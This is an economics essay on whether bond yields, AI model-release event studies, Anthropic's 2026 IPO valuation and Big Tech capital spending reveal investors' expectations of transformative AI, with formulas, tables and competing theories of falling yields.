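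Other changes to the model can strengthen or reverse the effect. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that households that are richer when transformative AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. He finds that the resulting competition for wealth substantially raises interest rates before AI arrives. In his later model, where gains from AI are uneven, rates fall instead.

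### Real yields since 2023

Long-term real yields have risen a great deal since the original post. My Money Blog's *TIPS Real Yields August 2023* (2023) put them at about 2% for longer maturities. Halperin gave a 30-year figure of 2.75% for 31 March 2026. On 20 August, the US Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, the highest auction yield since October 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The market report *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives 3.19% for 23 November. The record is 4.40%, set between 1998 and 2001, but Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (2026) points out that few of these bonds existed then and their prices swung widely.

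The 30-year real yield is about 1.6 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI explained the whole rise, and investors had given transformative AI no chance before, they would now have to give it at least a 38% chance. If investors have log utility, the same rise could instead mean that they expect growth to be 1.6 percentage points faster each year for thirty years.

Yields at different maturities help to separate these readings. In the worked example, a 20% chance of an early AI transformation raises ten-year yields more than thirty-year yields. On 23 November the ten-year real yield was 2.78%, lower than the thirty-year yield, and it had risen by less since 2022. Investors often demand extra yield for lending for longer, which could hide some of the effect. But a strong belief in explosive growth within ten years should still have been visible in these yields, so that belief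 is unlikely to explain most of the rise in real yields.

Inflation is a more common explanation. Tipswatch attributes the rise in real yields during 2026 mostly to an inflation shock. TIPS payments rise with prices, so expected inflation should not raise their yields directly. It can still raise them by leading the Federal Reserve to raise rates. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a report on the ten-year TIPS auction of 19 November, fits this account. It reports that US prices had risen 3.8% over the year to October, but the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year yields was only 2.15 percentage points. Investors apparently expected the Fed to bring inflation down.

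At the end of November, traders expected three quarter-point rate rises by the middle of 2027, as *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) reports. Such expectations can move short-term yields a lot, but if rates stayed 0.75 percentage points higher for two years and then fell back, the average over thirty years would rise by only 0.05 points. For 30-year yields to rise much more, investors must expect high rates for far longer or demand more compensation for the risk of holding long bonds. Expected long-run inflation does not explain most of the rise, since ordinary 30-year yields closely followed real ones in the summer, as DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) notes. TIPS yields also jumped sharply after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and after the start of the US-Iran war, as Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026)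 shows.

Faster growth may also have played a part. The US economy grew 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, though one quarter is weak evidence about the next thirty years. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compares the present with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and lasted about eight years. He concludes that real rates are now too low if new technology can raise productivity growth for a sustained period.

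AI can raise rates even if investors expect no explosion in growth, because companies borrow to build data centres. Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion and thinks this demand for capital is probably already pushing up rates. Policymakers disagree about the longer-run effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. Fed chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

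Government deficits are another possible explanation, since a government that borrows more competes for the same savings. Rachel (2025) estimates in *What Next for r\*?* that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the long-run real rate in advanced economies by about five percentage points over half a century. Larger deficits would partly reverse that decline. To test how much deficits contributed to the recent rebound, Christensen and Rudebusch use four models of bond prices to estimate, day by day, the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. They then add up the changes in the three-day windows around important fiscal news. These changes account for only about 20% of the rise between 2020 and 2025, and probably less, because Christensen and Rudebusch counted fiscal events generously. Changes around Fed meetings explain none of the rise.

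Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, and their data end before real yields climbed again in 2026. AI news does not explain the rise, because their estimates of the long-run real rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around major model releases. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, the rate should have risen if investors saw the releases as signs of faster progress.

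## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

The level of a bond yield reflects beliefs about inflation, deficits and the Federal Reserve as well as AI. Changes in yields around AI news are easier to interpret, because unrelated influences should roughly cancel out over many dates. Andrews and Farboodi apply this idea to releases of new AI models. Like Christensen and Rudebusch, they find a fall in yields, although the basic formula for real rates predicts a rise.

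### Measuring the response

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose the four companies whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They counted only major updates, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Their 2025 version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. According to MIT Sloan, there were 15 of these.

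For each release, the paper measures how yields changed from 15 or 30 trading days before it to the same number of days after. The window starts early because information can leak from people who see a model before the public does. METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. The window ends late because investors may need time to work out what a model can do. But a wider window also captures more yield changes caused by news unrelated to AI.

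The windows overlap heavily, since 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period contained only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that splits each day's change among all the windows open on that day:

change in yield on day t = sum of α(j) over all releases with t in their window + noise

Here j is the number of trading days since the release, negative if the release is still to come. If a Tuesday falls three trading days after one release and ten before another, the regression models that day's change as α(3) + α(−10) plus noise. Adding up α over the whole window gives the total change around a typical release. The calculation assumes that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi accept that this is imperfect but prefer it to ignoring the overlap.

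Ordinary statistical formulas can be unreliable with so few releases, so the paper uses two tests that work in small samples. One, a permutation test, compares the real result with results from 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real list. It assumes that release dates are effectively random within each year, which could be wrong if, for example, a company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one.

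The time-shift test allows for such clustering. It keeps the real release dates but slides the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, then checks whether the fall in yields is larger in the unshifted series than in the shifted ones. The test assumes that yields fluctuate in the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop releases after 7 July 2025.

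### How far yields fell

At some maturities, yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average. They began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release and were still lower six weeks after it. Yields fell on both inflation-protected US government bonds (TIPS) and ordinary Treasuries.

Andrews and Farboodi tested many maturities of both kinds of bond, and a few of those tests would look significant by chance. The table gives p-values corrected for this. Each is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

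| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is only suggestive. Only one of the four results passes the usual threshold, and the correction also does not account for the choice between two windows. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value would account for that choice, giving 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

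The split in the other two rows is stronger evidence. It is based on forecasts from Metaculus, where people predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic ability and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median predicted date moved closer around the time of 17 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi class as good news about the speed of AI progress, and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 good-news releases. Even after doubling, the p-values are 0.014 and 0.06.

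They also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 over the 15-day window, so yields tended to fall most around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward most. Over the 30-day window it was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

Oddly, yields did not rise when the news was bad. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around good-news releases and 0.5 points around bad-news ones. But that forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so the comparison depends on a few early releases.

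Around the releases, the S&P 500 and shares of Nvidia, whose chips several AI companies use, mostly moved as they did around random dates. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with government bond yields.

### Other news and early leaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. A banking crisis sends investors into government bonds, which lowers yields, and researchers could easily mistake this for an effect of GPT-4. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated their event study without each release in turn, and then without each possible pair and trio. Yields still fell around good news each time, although dropping certain pairs or trios made the fall statistically insignificant.

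They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The fall around good-news releases remained significant at longer maturities, both with these controls and when they drew their random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or the publication of economic statistics. This makes it less likely that yields fell only because releases coincided with one of those events.

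The original study covered only 2023 and 2024, so data from 2025 provide a partly new test. Yields fell again around the nine good-news releases of 2025, but the estimate is imprecise because there are so few dates.

The timing is harder to interpret because a fall in yields that begins two or three weeks before a release could come from leaks or from something unrelated. If leaks began even earlier, the study would underestimate the true effect. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that bets on GPT-5's release date began to shift only four days before the release, though information about how good the model would be had been coming out gradually for months.

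Shorter windows around a release leave less time for other news to affect yields. For the 17 releases in the earlier version of the study, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) report in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and by 9.0 over fifteen, so most of the fall came close to the release. PIMCO, a large bond manager, looked only at release days, of which it counted 43 since January 2023. It added up the changes on those days in the real interest rate that investors expect from five to ten years ahead, including any compensation they demand for holding long bonds. That rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on release days, but rose by about 100 over the whole period.

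PIMCO does not report how often chance would produce a total fall this large. If the rate typically moves by six basis points a day, the sum over 43 unrelated days would usually be within about 40 points of zero, so a fall of 100 would be unusual. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that AI may be good for bonds. Christensen and Rudebusch's total was about a quarter to a third as large, but they tried to exclude the compensation investors receive for holding long-term bonds. PIMCO estimates that this compensation accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases, so excluding it from PIMCO's total would bring the two results closer.

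### What the fall could mean in the simplest model

In the standard theory, a fall in yields can reflect lower expected growth, more uncertainty about growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance). Andrews and Farboodi use two comparisons to tell these explanations apart.

The first compares an ordinary Treasury with a TIPS that matures on the same day. Both are worthless to investors after an extreme outcome. If the chance of such an outcome within ten years falls from 20% to 10%, the chance that the bonds will be useful rises from 80% to 90%. Both prices then rise by 12.5%, so the ratio between them does not change.

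This ratio changed at maturities of nine years and more, where ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS. Investors therefore cannot have revised only their view of extreme outcomes. They probably also came to expect less long-run inflation. But a lower chance of an extreme outcome could still explain the entire fall in TIPS yields, with lower expected inflation explaining the extra fall in ordinary Treasury yields.

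The second comparison uses forward rates, which are the rates investors can lock in today for lending that starts in the future. Andrews and Farboodi look at real lending that begins ten years from now, when they assume that AI's effect on long-run growth has set in. For a loan that lasts n years from then, the forward rate in their model is roughly

f = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²n

As before, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, γ is risk aversion and g is expected growth. The new term, σ², measures how unsure investors are about the long-run growth rate. It matters more for longer loans because a mistake about a permanent growth rate compounds. If investors change their minds about g or δ, all these forward rates move by the same amount, but a change in σ² moves the longer-dated ones more.

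Around releases, the rates shifted down by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates, with no detectable tilt. If γ is 2, expected consumption growth would have to fall by 0.049 percentage points a year to explain the shift. A fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would also explain it, as would some mixture of the two.

Multiplied by 30 releases, this would mean investors cut their forecast of annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Neither total is believable. The second would require investors in late 2022 to have put that chance at 2.93% or more, which alone would have added almost three points to real yields, but the 30-year real yield was then only 1.6%. Both totals are also too high because the calculation averages over whole windows instead of using the regression,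 and the windows overlap, so multiplying by 30 counts many of the same days several times.

The estimate for a single release is more reasonable, but it would still be strange for investors to expect less growth because AI is arriving sooner. Surveys of long-term growth forecasts taken shortly before and after major releases could test this interpretation. If forecasters do not lower their estimates when yields fall, either bond investors disagree with them or the simple model is wrong.

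### Open-weight models and the opposite reaction

Almost all the models in the main sample are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's own services or its partners'. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, modify and run the model. Björkegren studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between November 2022 and August 2025. The open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and several from DeepSeek and Mistral. The table shows the change in Treasury yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it.

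| Maturity | Open-weight releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −4.5 | −9.8 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | +11.6 | −19.8 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | +12.8 | −19.5 | 32.3 |
| 30 years | +12.8 | −17.6 | 30.4 |

When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the two reactions nearly cancel out, and the remaining effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Any changes in investors' long-run growth expectations around these releases therefore added up to little, which is another reason to reject the enormous totals above.

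The rise in yields around open-weight releases is the weaker part of the finding. At the 30-year maturity its p-value is 0.06, and in several of Björkegren's checks it could be due to chance. The gap in yield movements between open-weight and closed releases is much more robust and does not depend on any single release. The gap also appears in TIPS yields but is about half as large, because expected inflation rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones.

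Andrews and Farboodi tried something similar by adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list. Yields still fell around good news, but the fall was less statistically significant, as we would expect if some of the added releases had the opposite effect.

Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to publish their models' parameters. Björkegren split the releases by performance, by distance from the best model of the day and, among open-weight models, by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these factors consistently explained the pattern. The direction of the Metaculus forecast, which mattered so much in Andrews and Farboodi's analysis, did not consistently explain it in his pooled sample either. Among closed releases alone, he found a larger fall in yields when the forecast date moved closer,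 but the estimate was very imprecise.

Open-weight and closed models use much the same technology, so if yields really do respond differently to their releases, investors cannot be reacting only to what AI can do. They may be reacting to who will profit from it or who will need to borrow to use it. With roughly two dozen releases of each kind, unrelated news could also have produced the difference.

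### Gains that bondholders do not share

The simplest model assumes one representative investor who receives the whole economy's consumption. But many people own few or no shares, and AI could make the economy richer while leaving them worse off. Maresca's 2026 model is based on this difference. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the riskless interest rate falls to nearly zero.

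Andrews and Farboodi describe how this can happen. AI moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds gain little from this shift, and AI may also reduce the value of their work. They expect to consume less in future even as the economy booms, so they will accept a low return in exchange for safety.

Björkegren's results fit this explanation fairly well. An open-weight model lets many firms and households use AI cheaply, and its developer keeps less of the profit. If bondholders expect to share in the gains, they have less reason to save, so yields should rise.

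In Maresca's model, expecting transformative AI lowers yields only slightly, at every maturity and even if firms adopt AI quickly, so a large cumulative fall after AI releases would need another cause. The model also predicts that the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, will rise from 6% a year to more than 20%. Nobody can observe this premium directly, but surveys of investors' expected returns could show whether it rises when AI news is good. The best evidence would come from asking households about their own future consumption before and after a release. If Maresca is right, people with large shareholdings should become more optimistic and people who rely on wages should become less optimistic.

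### A race for wealth

A year earlier, Maresca modelled a race for wealth that raises interest rates instead. In that model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives. If households then receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour.

Capital then earns its normal return and also gives its owner a larger share of the AI labour, which bonds do not. If bonds paid no more than capital's normal return, every household would want to borrow without limit to buy capital. The interest rate has to rise until such borrowing is no longer profitable. The extra interest is larger when AI is more likely to arrive soon and when the wages it will take over are worth more.

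The table gives the resulting real interest rates in the first year, assuming 30% growth after AI arrives. Maresca uses two sets of predictions of when AI will arrive, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus.

| Forecast of AI's arrival | Division of AI labour | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equal | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Proportional to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% |
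| Metaculus | Equal | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | Proportional to wealth | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Households in the model initially save around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Because they all save equally, none gains relative to the others, and they only consume less.

Thirty-year real yields were about 3% in November 2026, far below the 12% in the table. This alone does not refute the model, because most households probably do not hold these beliefs about AI. The fall in yields after releases is stronger evidence against it, because news that brings AI closer should intensify the race and raise yields. The difference between open-weight and closed releases also contradicts the model. If anybody can run a powerful AI model, owning more capital should matter less for controlling AI labour, so open-weight releases should weaken the race and lower yields relative to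 closed ones, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

Still, the race could be real but have a smaller effect than whatever is lowering yields. Its distinctive sign would be a growing gap between interest rates and the return firms earn on new capital, because in the model saving pushes that return down while competition holds interest rates up. If both fell together after good AI news, the race could not be the main cause.

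### More saving by the rich

Wealthy people save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI makes them richer still, some of their extra savings may go into bonds. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) includes this saving behavior in a model of the AI boom. In the January version, gains from AI go mainly to owners of capital, whose saving rate rises with their wealth. The extra saving lowers the return that investors require, which makes it easier to finance more AI.

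Caballero's explanation is more optimistic than Maresca's, because yields can fall even if everyone expects to consume more, as long as the rich save much of their gain. Under Caballero's explanation, the buyers of bonds after good AI news would be wealthy people with new gains to invest, while under Maresca's they would be savers who fear falling behind. Data on purchases by different groups could distinguish the two explanations. Total trading in Treasuries was no higher than usual around releases, but that does not show who was buying.

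If good AI news made shareholders richer, share prices should have jumped when yields fell, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's stock showed no unusual moves. Some of the gains may have gone to owners of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose shares did not trade on public markets during these years.

A later version of the model also predicts something different for the early years. Caballero explains in the abstract that optimism first raises the real interest rate, because firms need money to install new capital and investors must postpone consumption to provide it. Rates are lower only if the boom lasts long enough for the economy to settle with much more capital. Good news should then raise short-term real rates and lower distant ones. Around the good-news releases, however, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, which is hard to reconcile with this version.

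### Safer government debt

Kung and colleagues argue that Treasuries are risky and that good news about AI makes them safer, whereas every explanation so far has treated them as riskless. Lustig's *America's Risky Debt* (2026) develops the premise that investors price US government bonds as risky debt.

When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises, but much government spending does not. Medicare spending, for example, depends mainly on how many people turn 65. Kung and colleagues cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth is a tenth of a percentage point lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion, while mandatory spending on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth raises revenue by more than it raises spending, so government bondholders are in effect betting on growth.

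They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. With an extra 0.5 points, federal debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. The implied fall in yields is less clear, because the figure for an extra 0.1 points of growth is about 70 basis points in the main text but 101 in the endnotes.

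With the lower figure, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only 0.013 percentage points per release to explain the nine-point fall around releases. That is far more believable than the cut of 0.049 points that Andrews and Farboodi infer from the simple model.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this effect in two other markets. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so the price of swaps on US government debt should fall when that debt becomes safer, but the price of five-year swaps hardly moved. Corporate bond yields should also have fallen by less than Treasury yields, since good news for the government's budget does not directly help a company repay its debts, but there was no sign of this around good news. This evidence is not decisive, because the budget gains build up over thirty years and a five-year swap covers only the first five. AI news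 may also have made companies safer.

Björkegren's results also don't fit the fiscal explanation well. A free model that raises productivity should also raise tax revenue and so lower yields, yet yields rose around open-weight releases. Comparing countries could help test the explanation. If it is right, good AI news should lower yields most where governments have heavy debts and most of their spending does not grow with the economy. It should have little effect where investors already consider government debt completely safe.

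Tax cuts could also undo the effect. Kung and colleagues note that Congress used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. If investors expect Congress to do the same with revenue gains from AI, they will not consider their bonds much safer. This could be tested too, since yields should respond less to new model releases after a law commits future revenue gains to tax cuts.

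### Fear of losing work

PIMCO favours precautionary saving as an explanation, alongside the fiscal one. Someone who thinks she might lose her job to AI has good reason to save more, even if she expects the economy to do well. If many people do this and choose safe assets, government bond yields fall. PIMCO contrasts this with the late 1990s, when new technology made most workers more productive and the income gains were widespread.

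Andrews and Farboodi found almost no role for uncertainty in their forward-rate comparison, but they measured uncertainty about the growth of total consumption more than ten years ahead. Their test would not detect a worker's uncertainty about her job next year, which can exist even when total growth is perfectly predictable. TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good news, which fits a worry about the next few years.

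The precautionary saving explanation overlaps with Maresca's 2026 model, in which the people who price bonds expect to lose from AI, but here they only fear that they might. Surveys could separate the two by asking workers what income they expect and what range of incomes they think possible. If precautionary saving is the explanation, that range should widen after a major release, even if the average stays the same. People in jobs that AI can do should also save more than people in other jobs, and the response should be weaker in countries with generous unemployment benefits.

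The explanation accounts less well for open-weight models, which can replace workers just as closed ones can. Björkegren also found some evidence that stock-market volatility rose around open-weight releases relative to closed ones, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty explained the falling yields. But share prices can be stable while workers are anxious, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

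### Borrowing to build data centres

Corporate borrowing for data centres, by contrast, pushes yields up. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June. Analysts gave this borrowing as one reason 30-year Treasury yields rose in May to their highest level since 2007, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve.

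*How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes several ways this borrowing adds to the long-term debt that investors must absorb. The effect may have limits. Since late 2025, the largest AI borrowers have had to pay gradually higher yields relative to Treasuries (MSCI, *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields*, 2026). The less their bonds resemble Treasuries, the less they compete for the same buyers.

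Borrowing could also help explain the reaction to open-weight models. Björkegren suggests that these models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and that most of these firms have less cash than the big technology companies and would need to borrow. If so, smaller firms should borrow more in the months after an important open-weight release than after a closed one.

Yields can fall when new models are released even if demand for credit is rising. Companies often sell bonds long after the AI progress that persuaded them to build, so a study of release dates would miss most of the effect of this borrowing on yields. By PIMCO's calculation, the forward real rate rose by about 200 basis points in total on days without a release.

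## The growth that AI investment and share prices imply

Share prices and technology firms' spending on data centres bear directly on whether AI companies will earn what their shareholders hope for. Bond yields cannot show this, because they reflect the prospects of savers in general. We can turn share prices or spending into a forecast by working out what would have to happen to justify them.

### From a price back to profits

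Reverse valuation starts from a company's share price and solves for the profits that would justify it, whereas an analyst normally forecasts profits and discounts them to reach a price.

Suppose a company is worth V today and its shareholders want a yearly return r. After T years each share must be worth (1 + r)^T times as much. If the company also issues new shares, so that their number grows at a yearly rate d, the whole company must be worth more still. Dividing that future value by k, the multiple of yearly profit at which the shares will then sell, gives the profit the company needs. Dividing again by the share of revenue that it keeps as profit gives the revenue:

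R = V × (1 + r)^T × (1 + d)^T / (k × m × (1 − τ))

Here m is the operating margin (profit before tax and interest as a share of revenue) and τ is the tax rate. The formula assumes the company pays no dividends before year T.

### What Anthropic's flotation price required

Anthropic was the first major developer of frontier AI models to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and the shares were trading at about $87 some days later. The $83 price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The larger figure is the better starting point because people who turn options into shares will own part of the future profits. For the same reason, thezvi's *Anthropic Files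 Its S-1* counts the company's convertible notes as shares. The extra shares sold to the underwriters matter much less. Anthropic (2026) reported at closing that the underwriters had bought all 147 million available to them, which is less than 1% of the roughly 18 billion shares implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. Kiplinger, citing the company's filing, reports revenue of $33.2 billion, computing and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The run-rate reached $81 billion at the end of October. But the German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie* reports that growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Computing costs also rose from 48% of revenue to about 58%.

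Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year until the end of 2030, the number of shares grows 2% a year, and the shares then sell for 25 times that year's profit. Suppose also that the operating margin is 30% and the tax rate is 21%. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would have to grow to $2.20 trillion to give investors their return, and to $2.38 trillion to also offset the new shares. At 25 times profit, Anthropic would need to earn $95 billion after tax in 2030, or $120 billion before tax, which would take revenue of about $401 billion at a 30% margin.

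Analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to be $54.6 billion in 2026, so it would have to grow more than sevenfold in four years. *Anthropic Aktie* gives a consensus forecast of $126.9 billion for 2027, with estimates from 13 analysts ranging from $105.0 billion to $153.9 billion. If Anthropic meets the consensus, its revenue would have to grow 47% a year for the following three years. Revenue would then be $186 billion in 2028, close to the $190–200 billion forecast that, according to a report carried by Euronext, the valuation was based on in August.

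The margin and tax rate in the example come from econjared's *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, which calculates that a $2 trillion valuation would require $519 billion of revenue in 2031. But its stated assumptions give about $640 billion, or about $480 billion at the final $1.5 trillion valuation.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their base values. The last row changes all four together.

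| Assumption | Base | Easier case | Revenue needed in 2030 | Harder case | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 30% | 40% | $301bn | 20% | $602bn |
| Share price as a multiple of profit | 25 | 35 | $287bn | 15 | $669bn |
| Yearly return investors want | 10% | 8% | $373bn | 15% | $479bn |
| Yearly growth in number of shares | 2% | 0% | $371bn | 5% | $451bn |
| All four | | | $185bn | | $1,346bn |

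Over four years, the revenue needed depends most on margins and the final multiple. The required return matters more if profits take longer to arrive, because each year of delay raises the revenue needed by about 12%. With a delay until 2035, that revenue would be $713 billion.

Investors can easily count dilution twice. When a company pays its staff in shares, we can count the cost either as a growing number of shares or as an operating expense. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but an *adjusted* profit of $1.6 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out pay in shares, so an investor should allow for dilution when using an adjusted margin but not when using full costs, which already include that pay.

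Some revenue forecasts are well above the $401 billion in the example. New Street Research expects $505 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects about $685 billion, though Goldman was also one of the banks selling the shares. With the other assumptions unchanged, New Street's forecast would justify the price at an operating margin of 24%, and Goldman's at 18%.

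Whether Anthropic can reach such margins depends mostly on computing costs. New Street puts them at $314 billion in 2030, or 62% of revenue, a larger share than in 2026. To keep 24% of revenue as profit, Anthropic could spend only about $70 billion a year on everything else. It spent about $16 billion on these other costs in the first nine months of 2026, so their annual rate could roughly trile while revenue rose more than ninefold. That is plausible for a software company, but Anthropic would have little room to cut prices in a price war.

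Other analysts make harsher assumptions. PitchBook (2026) calculated in June that even the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private funding round required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030. In proportion, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require roughly $540–700 billion. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion. The firm calculated that, at the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion, Anthropic would need profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035.

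Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, worked in the usual direction, from forecasts to a value. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* gives his three scenarios from October:

| Scenario | Revenue in 2036 | Operating margin | Cost of capital | Value of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | $200bn | Close to that of cheap, mass-market AI | Not given | −$373bn |
| Base | $1,000bn | 27.5% | 9.74% | $1,475bn |
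| Best | $1,500bn | 40% | 7.79% | $4,040bn |

The simple formula roughly agrees with Aswath Damodaran's base scenario. It requires revenue of about $870 billion when extended to 2036 with his margin. In November he lowered his estimate of Anthropic's value to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because he expected higher computing costs and more regulation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, he counted the company's commitments to lease computing power as nearly $500 billion of debt.

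In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance academic Ludovic Phalippou (2026) objects to such valuations, arguing that the inputs matter far more than the calculations and that nobody can forecast them for a company whose main product is only a few years old. The range from $185 billion to $1,346 billion supports him. Reverse valuation can show which beliefs would justify a price of $83, but not whether that price was right. Those beliefs fall well short of transformative AI. Revenue of $401 billion is slightly less than Google's today and about 1.3% of US output. Anthropic could reach it mostly by replacing other software and services, with little effect on economic growth.

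### What five firms' spending implies

To find beliefs about the whole economy, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment instead of share prices. They add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $155bn | $150bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
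| Share of US output | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of US output in the late 1990s. These shares of output are approximate because the firms also build abroad.

Each additional unit of capital produces less than the one before, so a firm that maximises its value builds data centres until the last one only just earns its cost. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI want 15% a year and that a quarter of the equipment wears out annually, so each dollar of capital must produce 40 cents a year. If productivity jumps, existing capital earns more than that, and the firm expands until the return falls back to 40 cents. In their model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a firm that wants three times as much capital must believe that productivity has tripled.

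They assume that before the boom the five firms invested only enough to replace worn-out equipment. Spending of $155 billion at a depreciation rate of 25% implies a capital stock of $620 billion. Now let productivity rise by a factor B. The firms spend $155 billion replacing old equipment, 620 × (B − 1) billion expanding in the first year, and then 620 × B × 0.25 billion in each of the next three years to maintain the larger stock. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, and solving for B gives

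B = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

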